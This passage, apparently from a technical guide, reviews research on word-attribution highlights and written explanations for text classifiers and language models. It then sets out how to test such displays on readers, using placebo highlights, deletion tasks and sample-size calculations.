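The ratings also don't help readers catch the most common kind of error in the examples above. In the festival problem, every tag is relevant and matches its partner, so a reliable second model should give them all high confidence.

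### Sources and passages in newer interfaces

Recent studies of language-model interfaces have mostly tested highlighted sources or extracts rather than attribution scores. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers at NASA edited drafts written by a language model and could ask a chatbot questions about four papers. One version of the interface highlighted sentences in the chatbot's answers, which users could click to see the source text. The other split the answers and papers into separate claims, and showed which claims in an answer had no support and which points from the papers it had left out.

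Participants reported less trust in the language model with the detailed version, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they kept about as much of the draft either way, with average similarity to the original of 0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means no edits. The researchers attribute this to time pressure and effort. Participants also rated the detailed version as less usable. The similarity score counts changed words, not whether people corrected the mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show which version led to better texts.

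The 97% tweet classifier showed a similar gap between stated trust and behaviour. People who saw highlights said they trusted it less, but they didn't seem to accept its mistakes any less often. In both cases, a questionnaire alone would have given the wrong idea of what people did.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared ways of helping people check facts that a language model had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the extracted answers were wrong. Participants had the full article, the three paragraphs most similar to the answer, or an explanation by a language model. People worked faster with the three paragraphs than with the full article, with comparable accuracy. People given the explanations were also faster, but they missed more errors.

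The model was prompted to justify the answer in its explanations, but for wrong answers it sometimes generated objections instead. Prompting it to look for problems might have produced more useful explanations. The paragraphs had no coloured words, but they led people to text that can contradict the output, as a good highlight should. Irons and colleagues think the full article may still be better for complex answers, where the relevant facts are less likely to fit into three paragraphs.

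In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests detecting these inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them. The highlights would then show readers reasons to doubt an answer, unlike most displays, which highlight reasons to believe it.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many of a language model's errors people catch when they see attribution scores over its input. The medical study from an earlier section comes close, but its colours showed the model's uncertainty about its own words. Participants agreed with the model more often and were no more accurate.

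### When highlights help readers catch errors

A highlight can expose an error when the marked words obviously don't justify the output. If a classifier calls a friendly review negative and the only strong colour is on "Iran", a reader has good reason to reject the label. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Springer and Whittaker of a system that judged the emotion in people's writing. Users saw from the highlights that the system was adding up the weights of single words and ignoring context, and their opinion of it fell.

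The same display hides an error when the marked words look convincing. The earlier sentence about the delayed trains contains no opinion of the film, but with "late", "delayed" and "screening" in red, the label "negative" seems well supported. Better attribution scores alone would not solve this problem, because a model that makes a plausible mistake often relies on plausible words, which a faithful attribution method would mark.

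Readers also need a way to judge the marked words. Moderators can use their own sense of what is offensive, and someone checking an extracted fact can read the source. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews had neither kind of check, and they followed the classifier more often when words were highlighted, even at random. In such tasks, highlights will mostly make people accept the model's output more often, which improves decisions only if the model is more accurate than they are.

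How highlights should appear depends on how much harm a missed error could do. When errors do little harm and the model is usually right, highlighting the words that support the output can cut checking time by a quarter to almost half. When a missed error could do serious harm, it is safer to mark text that might contradict the output, such as a conflicting sentence in the source, and to leave a text unmarked when no word in it had much effect on the output.

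## Alternatives to plain colour highlighting

A word's length, its rank in the sentence and several other factors slightly distort how important its colour makes it look. Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study, which used integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. One adjusted the colours to cancel the expected distortion, and the other replaced them with bars. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences in plain colour, 50 in corrected colour and 50 with bars.

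A designer can also explain the output in sentences. Readers strongly prefer this, but a fluent explanation can give reasons that the scores don't contain.

### Correcting the colours

The correction uses the statistical model from the first study, which predicts how important a reader will find a word from its saturation, its length and the other factors. For each word, a program compares two of these predictions:

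$$b = u(s_{\text{now}}, \text{this word}) - u(s_{\text{score}}, \text{reference word})$$

Here $u$ is the predicted importance, $s_{\text{now}}$ is the word's current saturation and $s_{\text{score}}$ is its saturation before any correction. The same reference word serves as the standard for every word. The program makes a word paler if $b$ is positive, which means readers are predicted to overrate the word, and darker if $b$ is negative.

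A change to one word's colour can alter the rank of the others, and therefore their predictions too. For this reason the program goes through the sentence 100 times and makes small changes. In round $k$, each word's saturation becomes

$$s_{\text{now}} - \alpha\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{100}\right)^2 \operatorname{sgn}(b)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the first change and $\operatorname{sgn}(b)$ is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of $b$. By round 51 the changes are a quarter of their original size, and by the end they are close to zero. The program also keeps every saturation between 0 and 1.

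In "many thanks 2scompany ...", for example, the program predicted that readers would overrate "thanks" and underrate the rest, so it made "thanks" paler and the rest darker. These adjustments removed between 76% and 100% of the predicted bias in the published examples. But those percentages come from the same statistical model that guided the adjustments, so they show only that the program reached its target.

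The target is debatable because nobody knows the correct rating for any word. To find a neutral reference, the researchers generated 10,001 random combinations of word and sentence properties, predicted the importance of each at half saturation, and chose the one with the median prediction. It describes a strongly negative word of 24.6 characters, in a sentence of about four words that the reader sees 130th. The researchers accept that no such word exists, because they need only a middling prediction. However, the combinations included words of up to 37 characters, so the median may not be typical of ordinary text. A different reference would make the whole display darker or paler.

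### Replacing the colours with bars

The bar display replaces the coloured background with a bar above each word. All the bars have the same width, so a long word gets no more ink than a short one with the same score. The top and bottom of the drawing area mark scores of 1 and 0. The researchers expected these fixed end points to discourage people from judging words against each other.

The table shows which factors, apart from the score, had a significant effect on ratings in at least one display.

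| Factor | Plain colour | Bars | Corrected colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | no | yes |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Sentence length | no | no | yes |
| Sentiment | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | no | yes |

Showing scores as bars removed the effect of word length. But a word's rank still mattered, so readers kept comparing words with each other even though every bar had a visible maximum.

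People also gave ratings about 0.4 of a point lower with bars than with plain colour, if we divide the shift on the hidden scale by the average distance between cut points. Corrected colours raised ratings by about 0.7 of a point. Neither shift is a mistake in itself, but if a company switched from colours to bars, its users might think the model relied less on every word, although no score had changed.

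The corrected colours did worse than the researchers' summary suggests. Ratings did not change with the order of presentation, which the researchers count as a success, but order had no significant effect with plain colour in this study either (p = 0.26), so there may have been no effect to remove. Word length still affected ratings, in a different pattern that the researchers call equally distorting. Sentence length, sentiment and capital letters also had significant effects, which they did not have with plain colour.

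The correction probably caused some of these effects. It adjusted for the influence of sentence length and sentiment that the first study had found with random scores. If that influence was weaker with real scores, the program overcorrected and created new distortions.

### When the colour no longer equals the score

After correction, two words with the same score can have different colours, so a legend that equates full colour with 0.32 would be false. The order of presentation is one of the model's inputs, so even the same sentence could change colour depending on when the reader saw it.

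Giving words with equal scores different colours could be defensible if the purpose of a display is to give readers the right impression. If readers overrate long words when the colours are equal, unequal colours might correct for that.

The argument depends on knowing how the reader interprets the colours, but the correction is based on the average of 50 crowdworkers reading short English reviews. Because readers' own opinions probably influence some of them more than others, Schuff and colleagues suggest adapting the correction to each reader. Two people reading the same text would then see different colours, which would make the text hard for them to discuss.

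The correction also seems out of proportion to the problem. Word length had only a small effect in the English data, and in the only test of the correction, more factors distorted readers' judgements than with plain colour. Developers or auditors who need to know the scores should see colours that match them. Corrected colours might suit a product with one stable group of readers, if the designer fits the correction to those readers, checks that it works and lets them see the original scores.

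### Highlights against written explanations

In a comparison by Naveed and colleagues, people overwhelmingly preferred written explanations to highlights. Each of 166 online shoppers saw six product reviews, along with a computer's prediction of whether each review was fake. They saw both kinds of explanation together and rated which was better on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to 2 (text much better). This produced 996 sets of ratings.

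| Quality | Average rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The effect size is the average rating divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large.

The preference for written explanations is clear, but it may not be a preference for text as a format, because the content differed too. The highlights showed attribution scores from a dedicated classifier. The written explanations came from ChatGPT 5.0, which had classified the reviews itself using a list of cues that ten interviewees had said they looked for. The researchers then used a second prompt to request a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" in simple language.

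One written explanation mentioned that the reviewer had bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. Highlighting can't express a contradiction like that, but the classifier behind the highlights may not have detected it. The same explanation criticised the review's punctuation, while the highlighted copy, at least as it appears in the paper, had no punctuation or capital letters. A fairer test of format would present the same attribution scores in colours to one group and in words to another.

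Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and help with the decision at 0.96, so participants seem to have given the same general judgement on most of the six qualities instead of assessing each separately. Only mental effort was fairly distinct, and the preference for text was weakest for that quality.

The significance tests treated all 996 ratings as independent, although each person gave six. This makes the results look more certain than they are, but it doesn't change the conclusion. Even if everyone had given the same rating six times, the average for mental effort would still be more than eight standard errors from zero. The use of only six reviews is a bigger limitation, since other reviews might produce different explanations.

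The study didn't test whether participants understood either model or became better at spotting fake reviews. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so none of its explanations were for a wrong answer. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure faithfulness, and warn that an explanation can make sense to people without being based on what the model did.

### What participants missed in the highlights

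Participants' comments help explain the ratings. Their main complaint was that the highlights came without reasons, as some of Qu and colleagues' interviewees had also found. One participant couldn't see "what is a reason between all that highlight", and another asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

Participants wanted different things explained. Some thought an explanation was about the review, such as the participant who wrote that "it shows whether the review is good". Others wanted to know how the AI had reached its verdict. Many combined the two, expecting a feature of the review to explain both why it was fake and why the computer had called it fake.

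A model's reasons for classifying a review can differ from what the review says, as they did for the classifier that counted "Iran" against a film. A written explanation can easily cover both in one sentence, and a reader then can't tell whether "the praise is repetitive" describes the review, the model's reasons or both. Highlights don't resolve this ambiguity either, but they don't give the impression that they have.

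A few participants liked highlights because they were quick to read. Some found the text long or repetitive, and several suggested combining a short explanation with a few highlights.

### Putting attribution scores into words

Attribution scores can also be the basis for a written explanation, most simply by filling in a template. For the review from the first section, the result might be "The words 'dull' and 'slow' counted most towards 'negative', and 'great' counted most against it." Every part of that sentence comes from the scores. The alternative is to give the words and scores to a language model and ask it for an explanation.

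*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of text with a coloured display. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read film reviews and news articles with each kind of explanation and guessed how a classifier had labelled each review or article. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how helpful the explanation was for guessing. The language model was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

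| Explanation | Correct guesses, films | Helpfulness, films | Correct guesses, news | Helpfulness, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured words | 90.8% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 5.26 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 5.63 |

For news articles, people found GPT-3.5's text the most helpful but guessed slightly less accurately with it than with the other two. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the result still shows why the preference in the fake-review study shouldn't be taken as evidence of understanding.

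GPT-3.5's advantage on film reviews may come partly from its explanations revealing the classifier's label, which was in its prompt. The researchers removed the label and similar words from the explanations, but a sentence such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still makes the label obvious.

A template can also fail by giving readers words without their context. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this by having a second language model, in place of human readers, predict how a question-answering model would answer a new question about the same passage. Naming the highest-scoring token changed the reader model's accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Quoting the highest-scoring sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but having a language model rewrite the top evidence as fluent prose raised it by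 only about 2. People might respond differently, particularly if they can see the words highlighted in place.

### Reasons that the scores do not contain

An attribution score measures how much credit a word received, but doesn't give the reason. A language model asked to explain the scores tends to supply a reason from its own knowledge. For example, it might write that "dull" had a high score because the classifier recognises complaints about pacing, which would combine a reported score with a guessed reason.

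Feldhus and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 added associations, such as which emotions the words suggest, in 48% of its explanations for film reviews and 90% of those for news. It summarised the text or the decision in 10% and 28% respectively. Participants liked these two features most. The eight who answered a questionnaire rated summaries 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and associations 4.5, but numerical scores only 2.4.

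GPT-3.5 also got the scores wrong. Its output for a news article described "group" and "growth" as important, though they had two of the lowest scores, and its output for a film review changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It misinterpreted negative scores in about a quarter of the film reviews, apparently because "negative" was also the name of a class. Captum's legend can cause the same confusion.

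GPT-3.5 was less likely than the templates to mention high-scoring words that seem irrelevant, such as "the", which a developer looking for faults needs to see. However, it questioned the classifier's label in 55% of the film reviews and 23% of the news articles that the classifier had got wrong, and almost never when the label was right. That could help a reader catch mistakes, but it reflects GPT-3.5's own reading of the text, so it should appear as a second opinion, separate from the explanation.

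Newer models probably misread fewer scores, but they still add reasons. In ELIA, an application by Eidt and Feldhus, the 2025-era model Qwen2.5-VL-72B receives a picture of the heatmap and a list of the strongest scores, and writes an explanation. The model then lists the claims in its explanation. A program checks them against the data, except that the model itself judges whether non-numerical claims are plausible. Depending on the attribution method, 87% to 92% of the claims passed.

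A claim can pass the check without being true. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation claimed that "The" was significant because it "set the formal tone". The program marked this as verified because the score for "The" was above a threshold, but it hadn't checked the stated reason. A reader who sees "verified" beside the whole sentence will probably trust the reason too.

ELIA's user study also doesn't show that the written explanations helped, because all 18 students had them. Students who knew more about language models didn't score significantly higher on the comprehension questions, and Eidt and Feldhus argue from this that the text reduced the advantage of experience. But every group scored between 95% and 100%, so there was hardly any room for experience to make a difference.

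The clearest evidence that written explanations can reflect more than the attribution scores comes from tabular data. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP scores into explanations for 400 people whom classifiers had predicted would default on a loan, leave a job, or fail a school year or the bar exam. The classifiers hadn't used protected attributes such as sex or race, and the researchers stated this in the prompt. Yet when they also disclosed a person's group, the explanations were less detailed for some historically disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. The protected attributes had no SHAP scores, so these differences must have come from the language models.

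The models also made plausible but false statements, more often for some groups because their members tended to have different values in the data. A more faithful language model removed that disparity, and withholding the protected attributes removed most of the other disparities. These attributes are harder to withhold from text, since the wording of a review or job application can reveal the writer's background.

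### Checking the text against the scores

Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from an explanation, compares them with the SHAP table and sends mistakes back to the language model to correct. This would have caught the misread negative scores but not the "formal tone", because a SHAP table doesn't include reasons.

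Measuring how much of the attribution a text mentions has the same limit, because it doesn't check what the text says about each factor. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, produced text that mentioned factors accounting for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. The text scored 0.81 on criteria meant to match human judgement, compared with 0.56 for raw SHAP output. So a written explanation can be easier to follow without leaving out much.

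The safest design is probably to keep the highlights and add a template sentence built from measurements, which can state facts that colour can't show. If a model needs only one of two words, the sentence could read "Removing 'dull' or 'slow' alone doesn't change the label, but removing both does." Measuring this takes three extra runs of the model, and the result gives readers part of the explanation they ask for. If a language model adds an interpretation, the display should show it separately and label it as an interpretation. No published study seems to have tested this combination on readers.

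| Format | What it conveys well | What it distorts or hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | where the high-scoring words are | small differences in score; long words look slightly stronger; no reasons | scanning whole texts, with exact scores one click away |
| Corrected colour | in principle, the intended impression for an average reader | the score itself; new distortions appeared in its one test | a stable group of readers on whom the designer has tested it |
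| Bars above words | the size of each score, whatever the word's length | readers still judge by rank; bars take up space and interrupt long texts | short texts in which readers compare words closely |
| Template sentence | the top words, their direction and any measured deletion effects | lower-scoring words; context, if the reader can't see the text | beside highlights, for readers who don't know what the colours mean |
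| Text by a language model | context and meaning, in the form readers like best | adds reasons, omits odd-looking words and may misreport scores | as a labelled interpretation, with the scores visible and checked |

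## Testing a display on readers

A display can mislead because its scores describe the model inaccurately, or because readers misunderstand accurate scores. A small team can test for the first problem by computer. It can test for the second by giving readers three tasks: estimating the scores from the display, predicting what happens when a word is deleted, and judging whether an output is right. The computer test comes first because it needs no participants and may show that the scores aren't worth displaying.

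### Checking the scores by computer

The simplest check is to delete words in order of their scores, highest first, until the model's label changes, and then repeat this in random order. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ran it on film reviews with a small neural network (this is not the Nguyen who is first author of *HoT*). In random order, the label changed after 68% of the words were deleted. With LIME scores, it changed after 20% when LIME used 500 altered copies of each text, and after 7% when it used 5,000. A team could therefore reject a good method because it used too few altered copies.

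Scores from deleting single words did best or nearly best, at 6%, but a check based on deletion favours them. A comparison between methods should also keep the same amount of text for each, as Huang and Chan's did.

Two more checks take little effort. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report at least one sanity check, such as replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and computing the scores again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the model learned. The other check is to reword the start of the prompt, which shows whether strong colour there comes from the word or its position. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), which covers five language models, the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model.

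If the real scores do no better than random ones, the team should stop and fix them. Even good scores don't guarantee that readers will understand the model. When Nguyen asked crowdworkers to guess the classifier's label from highlighted film reviews, they were right 52% of the time with random highlights and 85% to 87% with the better methods. But for individual texts, the deletion results correlated only moderately with the crowdworkers' accuracy. Most people guessed wrong on one review even though its highlights were accurate. The highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which the classifier had learned to associate with praise.

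### Five groups of readers

Each participant should see only one kind of display, so that what they learn from one design doesn't affect how they read another. Five groups are enough to test colour itself, the scores, the scaling and the concentration.

| Group | Scores shown | Score that gets full colour | Words coloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | – | none |
| Shuffled | the text's real scores, moved to random words | largest in the text | all |
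| Standard | real | largest in the text | all |
| Fixed scale | real | 0.32 in every text | all |
| Sparse | real | largest in the text | the top three |

All readers see the same texts and the model's output. All four coloured displays use the same two hues and have a legend. In the sparse version of "The plot is dull and slow, but the acting is great", "dull", "great" and "slow" keep their standard shades and the other words turn white. This lowers the effective number of coloured words from 5.1 to 2.9 without changing the scaling.

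The review looks the same in the standard and fixed-scale displays because its largest score happens to be 0.32. So the test also needs texts with low scores, such as "The film opens on Friday".

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled and plain | Does colour change people's answers even when it carries no information? |
| Standard and shuffled | Does it matter which words have the colour? |
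| Standard and plain | Is the display better than no highlights at all? |
| Fixed scale and standard | Does the scaling matter? |
| Sparse and standard | Does the concentration of visible colour matter? |

If a team saves money by testing the standard display against only one new design, with both a fixed scale and a three-word limit, it can't tell what effect each change had or which one to keep. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. The fixed scale may have raised it by ten points while the limit lowered it by five, or the reverse, or each change may work only with the other.

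Testing whether the two changes work better together requires a sixth group that gets both, and many more people. Brysbaert (2019) warns in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* that experiments with separate groups or combined effects can need 100, 200 or more participants. A small team would do better to test the changes separately first.

### Shuffled highlights as a placebo

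The group shown shuffled highlights serves the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. Even random highlights changed how people judged the hotel reviews. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared explanations only with no explanation, which can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation.

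Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo in an experiment with 796 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw two models' price predictions for the same Airbnb listing, with each model's error and a bar chart of the features it relied on. For each of ten pairs, they chose which model would be more accurate on new listings.

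The researchers trained one model in each pair on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate, so every question had a correct answer. Some participants saw charts for ridge or lasso regression, two simple kinds of model that the charts could describe directly. Others saw SHAP scores for a more complex model, and a placebo group saw random numbers in the same kind of chart. The researchers also used two sets of features, a "dense" one with 19 numerical features and a "sparse" one with eight more. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

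| Data | SHAP charts | Lasso charts | Ridge charts | Random charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| Sparse | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Both | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

On the sparse data, the placebo group, who saw meaningless charts, were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on screen, although the instructions had warned against relying on this. That strategy gives the right answer for six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which is very close to the group's scores.

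SHAP's 69.5% was 9.3 points above the placebo, but without a placebo group it would have looked like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing. Even the smaller gain may be overstated, because the two models behind the SHAP charts differed more in accuracy than the ridge or lasso pairs did, which may have made the choice easier. On the sparse data, readers did worse with ridge charts than with random ones, so a real explanation can be less useful than a meaningless one.

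The experiment had no group without charts, so it can't show whether random charts helped or harmed people compared with none. A random explanation isn't necessarily neutral. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Odd highlights could likewise put readers off a good model, and the standard display would then beat the shuffled one without helping anybody. Comparing the standard display with the plain group guards against mistaking that result for a benefit.

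Shuffling a text's own scores is better than inventing new ones, because the amount and concentration of colour stay the same. However, "the" may end up in the strongest colour, and readers may realise that something is wrong. Shuffling only among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs would make a more convincing placebo, but some of those highlights would be right by accident.

### Recovering the scores

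The tasks should have correct answers, because people can be equally happy with useful and useless explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. On a later test, people who had read real explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones, such as a restatement of the rules. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the computer agent that gave the explanations.

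The first task asks people to compare scores. The importance ratings in earlier experiments had no correct answer, but these questions do:

- Which word had the larger effect on the score for "negative", "great" or "slow"?
- Did "great" push the model towards "negative" or away from it?
- Which had the larger score, "dull" in the first text or "Friday" in the second?

The instructions should explain that "effect" means the size of the score, whether positive or negative. For the real scores, the answers are "great", "away" and "dull". The last question tests the scaling. With per-text scaling, "dull" and "Friday" both have full colour, so readers can answer only if they notice each text's maximum in the legend. The fixed scale should make the question easy.

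People in the shuffled group can do this task too, but their correct answers are the scores shown on their own screens. If they do as well as the standard group, both groups can read the colours. The plain group skips the task.

### Predicting deletion effects

The second task tests what readers think the colours mean for the model. A question could look like this:

> The model labelled this review "negative": "The plot is dull and slow, but the acting is great." If "slow" were deleted, would the output change?

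People answer "yes" or "no" and then say how sure they are. The instructions define the output as the label, because almost any deletion changes the probability a little. The question should also show the shortened text, so that people base their prediction on the exact text the model will receive.

To find the correct answer, the team runs the model on the review without "slow". Suppose the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.74, which is still above 0.50. The label stays "negative", so the correct answer is "no". A reader scores 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". The team shouldn't take the answer from the attribution score, because words with the same score of 0.20 can have different effects when deleted.

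Deleting a word is also a better basis for the answers than having a language model fill the gap. *Double Trouble* (2021) shows that attribution methods that fill gaps this way give words such as "hot" and "air" scores near zero when the rest of the phrase makes them easy to guess. The language model is likely to put the same word back, so the classifier's output hardly changes, even if it depends heavily on that word.

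The same paper reports that deleting one word has only a marginal effect on classification accuracy. If the team picked words at random, the label would rarely change, and people could score highly by always answering "no" without looking at the colours. A set of twelve questions should therefore have six where the label changes and six where it doesn't. The team should draw each six at random from a large pool, so that the colours are no more or less helpful than usual.

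Four extra questions, scored separately, can test whether colour makes readers expect an effect that doesn't exist. Each asks whether removing a strongly coloured word would change the model's output, and the correct answer is always "no". For example, if either "dull" or "slow" is enough to produce the output, removing "dull" changes nothing while "slow" remains. If people with the standard display answer "yes" much more often than people with plain text, the colour has misled them.

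The participants need to be people, although language models would be cheaper. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected 2,730 judgements from two language models to test written explanations of energy forecasts. A model used this way receives the scores as text, so its answers wouldn't show whether a person can tell two shades of blue apart.

### Accepting wrong outputs

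In the third task, participants see a text, the model's label and their group's display, and decide whether the label is right. Half of the labels should be wrong. The team reports how often participants accept correct labels and how often they accept wrong ones, as well as their overall accuracy. This task should come first in the session, or go to different participants, because questions about deletion would make people think harder about the model than ordinary readers do.

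*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes another way to get wrong outputs, which is to plant plausible misinformation in a language model's responses. The study measured how much the misinformation influenced the final work of 77 people. Researchers who plant errors know exactly where every mistake is, but the model's own mistakes are better for testing attribution displays. The model didn't produce the planted text by itself, so a map of the words that led to it would describe something that never happened.

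Testing people on reviews that the classifier mislabelled also shows whether they use the highlights. When the classifier in Nguyen's experiment had correctly called a review positive, people with ten random highlights guessed its label 65% of the time, probably helped by their own reading of the review. When it had wrongly called a positive review negative, they guessed its label only 36% of the time. Highlights from the deletion method raised these figures to 93% and 78%, so the gain was larger when people couldn't rely on their own reading.

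A pilot with a few people can show whether the tasks are sensitive enough. Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones, and people's accuracy on correctly labelled positive reviews fell from 94% with none replaced to 74% with eight replaced. If replacing that many words makes no difference in a pilot, the task probably can't detect a change in scaling either.

### How many people the test needs

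The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that would change the team's decision. Suppose 60% of answers to the deletion questions are correct with one display, and the team would adopt another if it raised this to 75%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of people in each group when everyone answers once:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

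Here $p_1$ is 0.60, $p_2$ is 0.75 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.675. $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.960 for a two-sided 5% level, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

$$n = \frac{(1.960 \times 0.662 + 0.842 \times 0.654)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 152$$

The test needs about 152 people per group. Telling 60% from 65% would need about 1,471, so a small team can't expect to detect small improvements.

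Asking each person twelve questions reduces the number of people, but not to a twelfth. Someone who misunderstands the legend will get many questions wrong for the same reason, so twelve answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from twelve people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

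In this test, $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. The team multiplies 152 by the design effect to get the number of answers per group, then divides that number by twelve to get the number of people.

| Correlation between one person's answers | Design effect | People per group, with twelve answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 |
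| 0.1 | 2.1 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 41 |
| 0.57 | 7.27 | 93 |

The last row uses a correlation that *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* found in repeated measurements of children. Answers to quiz questions probably vary more than a child's weight does, but only a pilot can show how much.

If everyone answers questions about the same twelve reviews, the result may not hold for other reviews, so it is better to draw each person's twelve questions from a pool of fifty or more. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, explain how to analyse such data with a model that treats both people and texts as random samples. For yes-or-no answers, the team needs the logistic version. The design effect above ignores differences between texts, so the numbers it gives are minimums.

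Five groups also allow several comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false positive. If the team plans three comparisons and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, the number of answers needed per group rises from 152 to 203. With twelve questions per person and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, each group needs 36 people, or 40 if one in ten drops out, which brings the whole test to about 200 people.

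A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two displays are equally good. In one of their experiments, Lukassen and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, but their analysis gave only a 35% probability that the effect was small enough to ignore. The team should decide in advance the largest difference it would ignore, perhaps five percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. It should also write down its main comparisons and scoring rules before collecting data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to answer at that stage, such as how the researchers select the outputs and what participants see.

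### What to change when the test fails

| Sign of failure | Likely reason | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting high-scoring words changes the label no sooner than deleting random ones | the scores are unfaithful or too noisy | use more samples or another method before testing readers |
| People can't tell which of two words in a text has the higher score | the shades are too similar | use a wider range of colour, or show bars or numbers |
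| People compare words correctly within a text but not between texts | per-text scaling hides the size of the scores | use a fixed scale |
| People mistake the direction of a word's effect | the hues or the legend are unclear | give each class its own hue and name it in the legend |
| People read the scores correctly but mispredict deletions | the scores aren't deletion effects | measure the deletions and state them in a sentence |
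| Shuffled highlights do as well as real ones in the deletion task | people rely on the text, or on the presence of colour | remove the highlights, or add information that people can use |
| People accept more wrong labels with highlights than without | the colour makes the label look justified | show evidence against the label, and leave texts with low scores unmarked |
| The sparse display makes people miss words that matter | the limit hides too much | colour more words, and state the share of attribution that is visible |

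The team won't know whether these changes help until it tests them. It should test one change at a time and use new participants, because people from the first round have already practised using the display.

### What a published figure should state

Readers of a paper or report can't click on a word to see its score, so the caption has to give them what they need to interpret the colours. It should state:

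- the attribution method, the output it explains and how the scores for tokens became scores for words
- the baseline, or whatever stands in for a missing word
- the scaling, including the score that gets full colour and any clipping or gamma
- the threshold below which words are left white, or that there is none
- the sign convention, meaning what each hue stands for and whether the figure omits negative scores
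- how the authors chose the examples, and from how many

Papers often leave out the last item, and readers can't work it out from the figure. If the authors looked at 200 maps and printed the three that made the most sense, the figure shows how good the method can look rather than how it usually performs. It is fairer to print a random selection that includes at least one text the model got wrong. Sarpong and Commey also ask for the number of samples and the random seeds, which can go in an appendix.

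For the review, a complete caption might read: "The colours show integrated gradients for the probability of 'negative', computed with a zero-embedding baseline and 50 steps. We summed token scores within words. Full colour means a score of 0.32 or more in every text. There is no threshold, and gamma is 1. Blue words raised the probability of 'negative' and orange words lowered it. We drew this review at random from the 200 in the test set."
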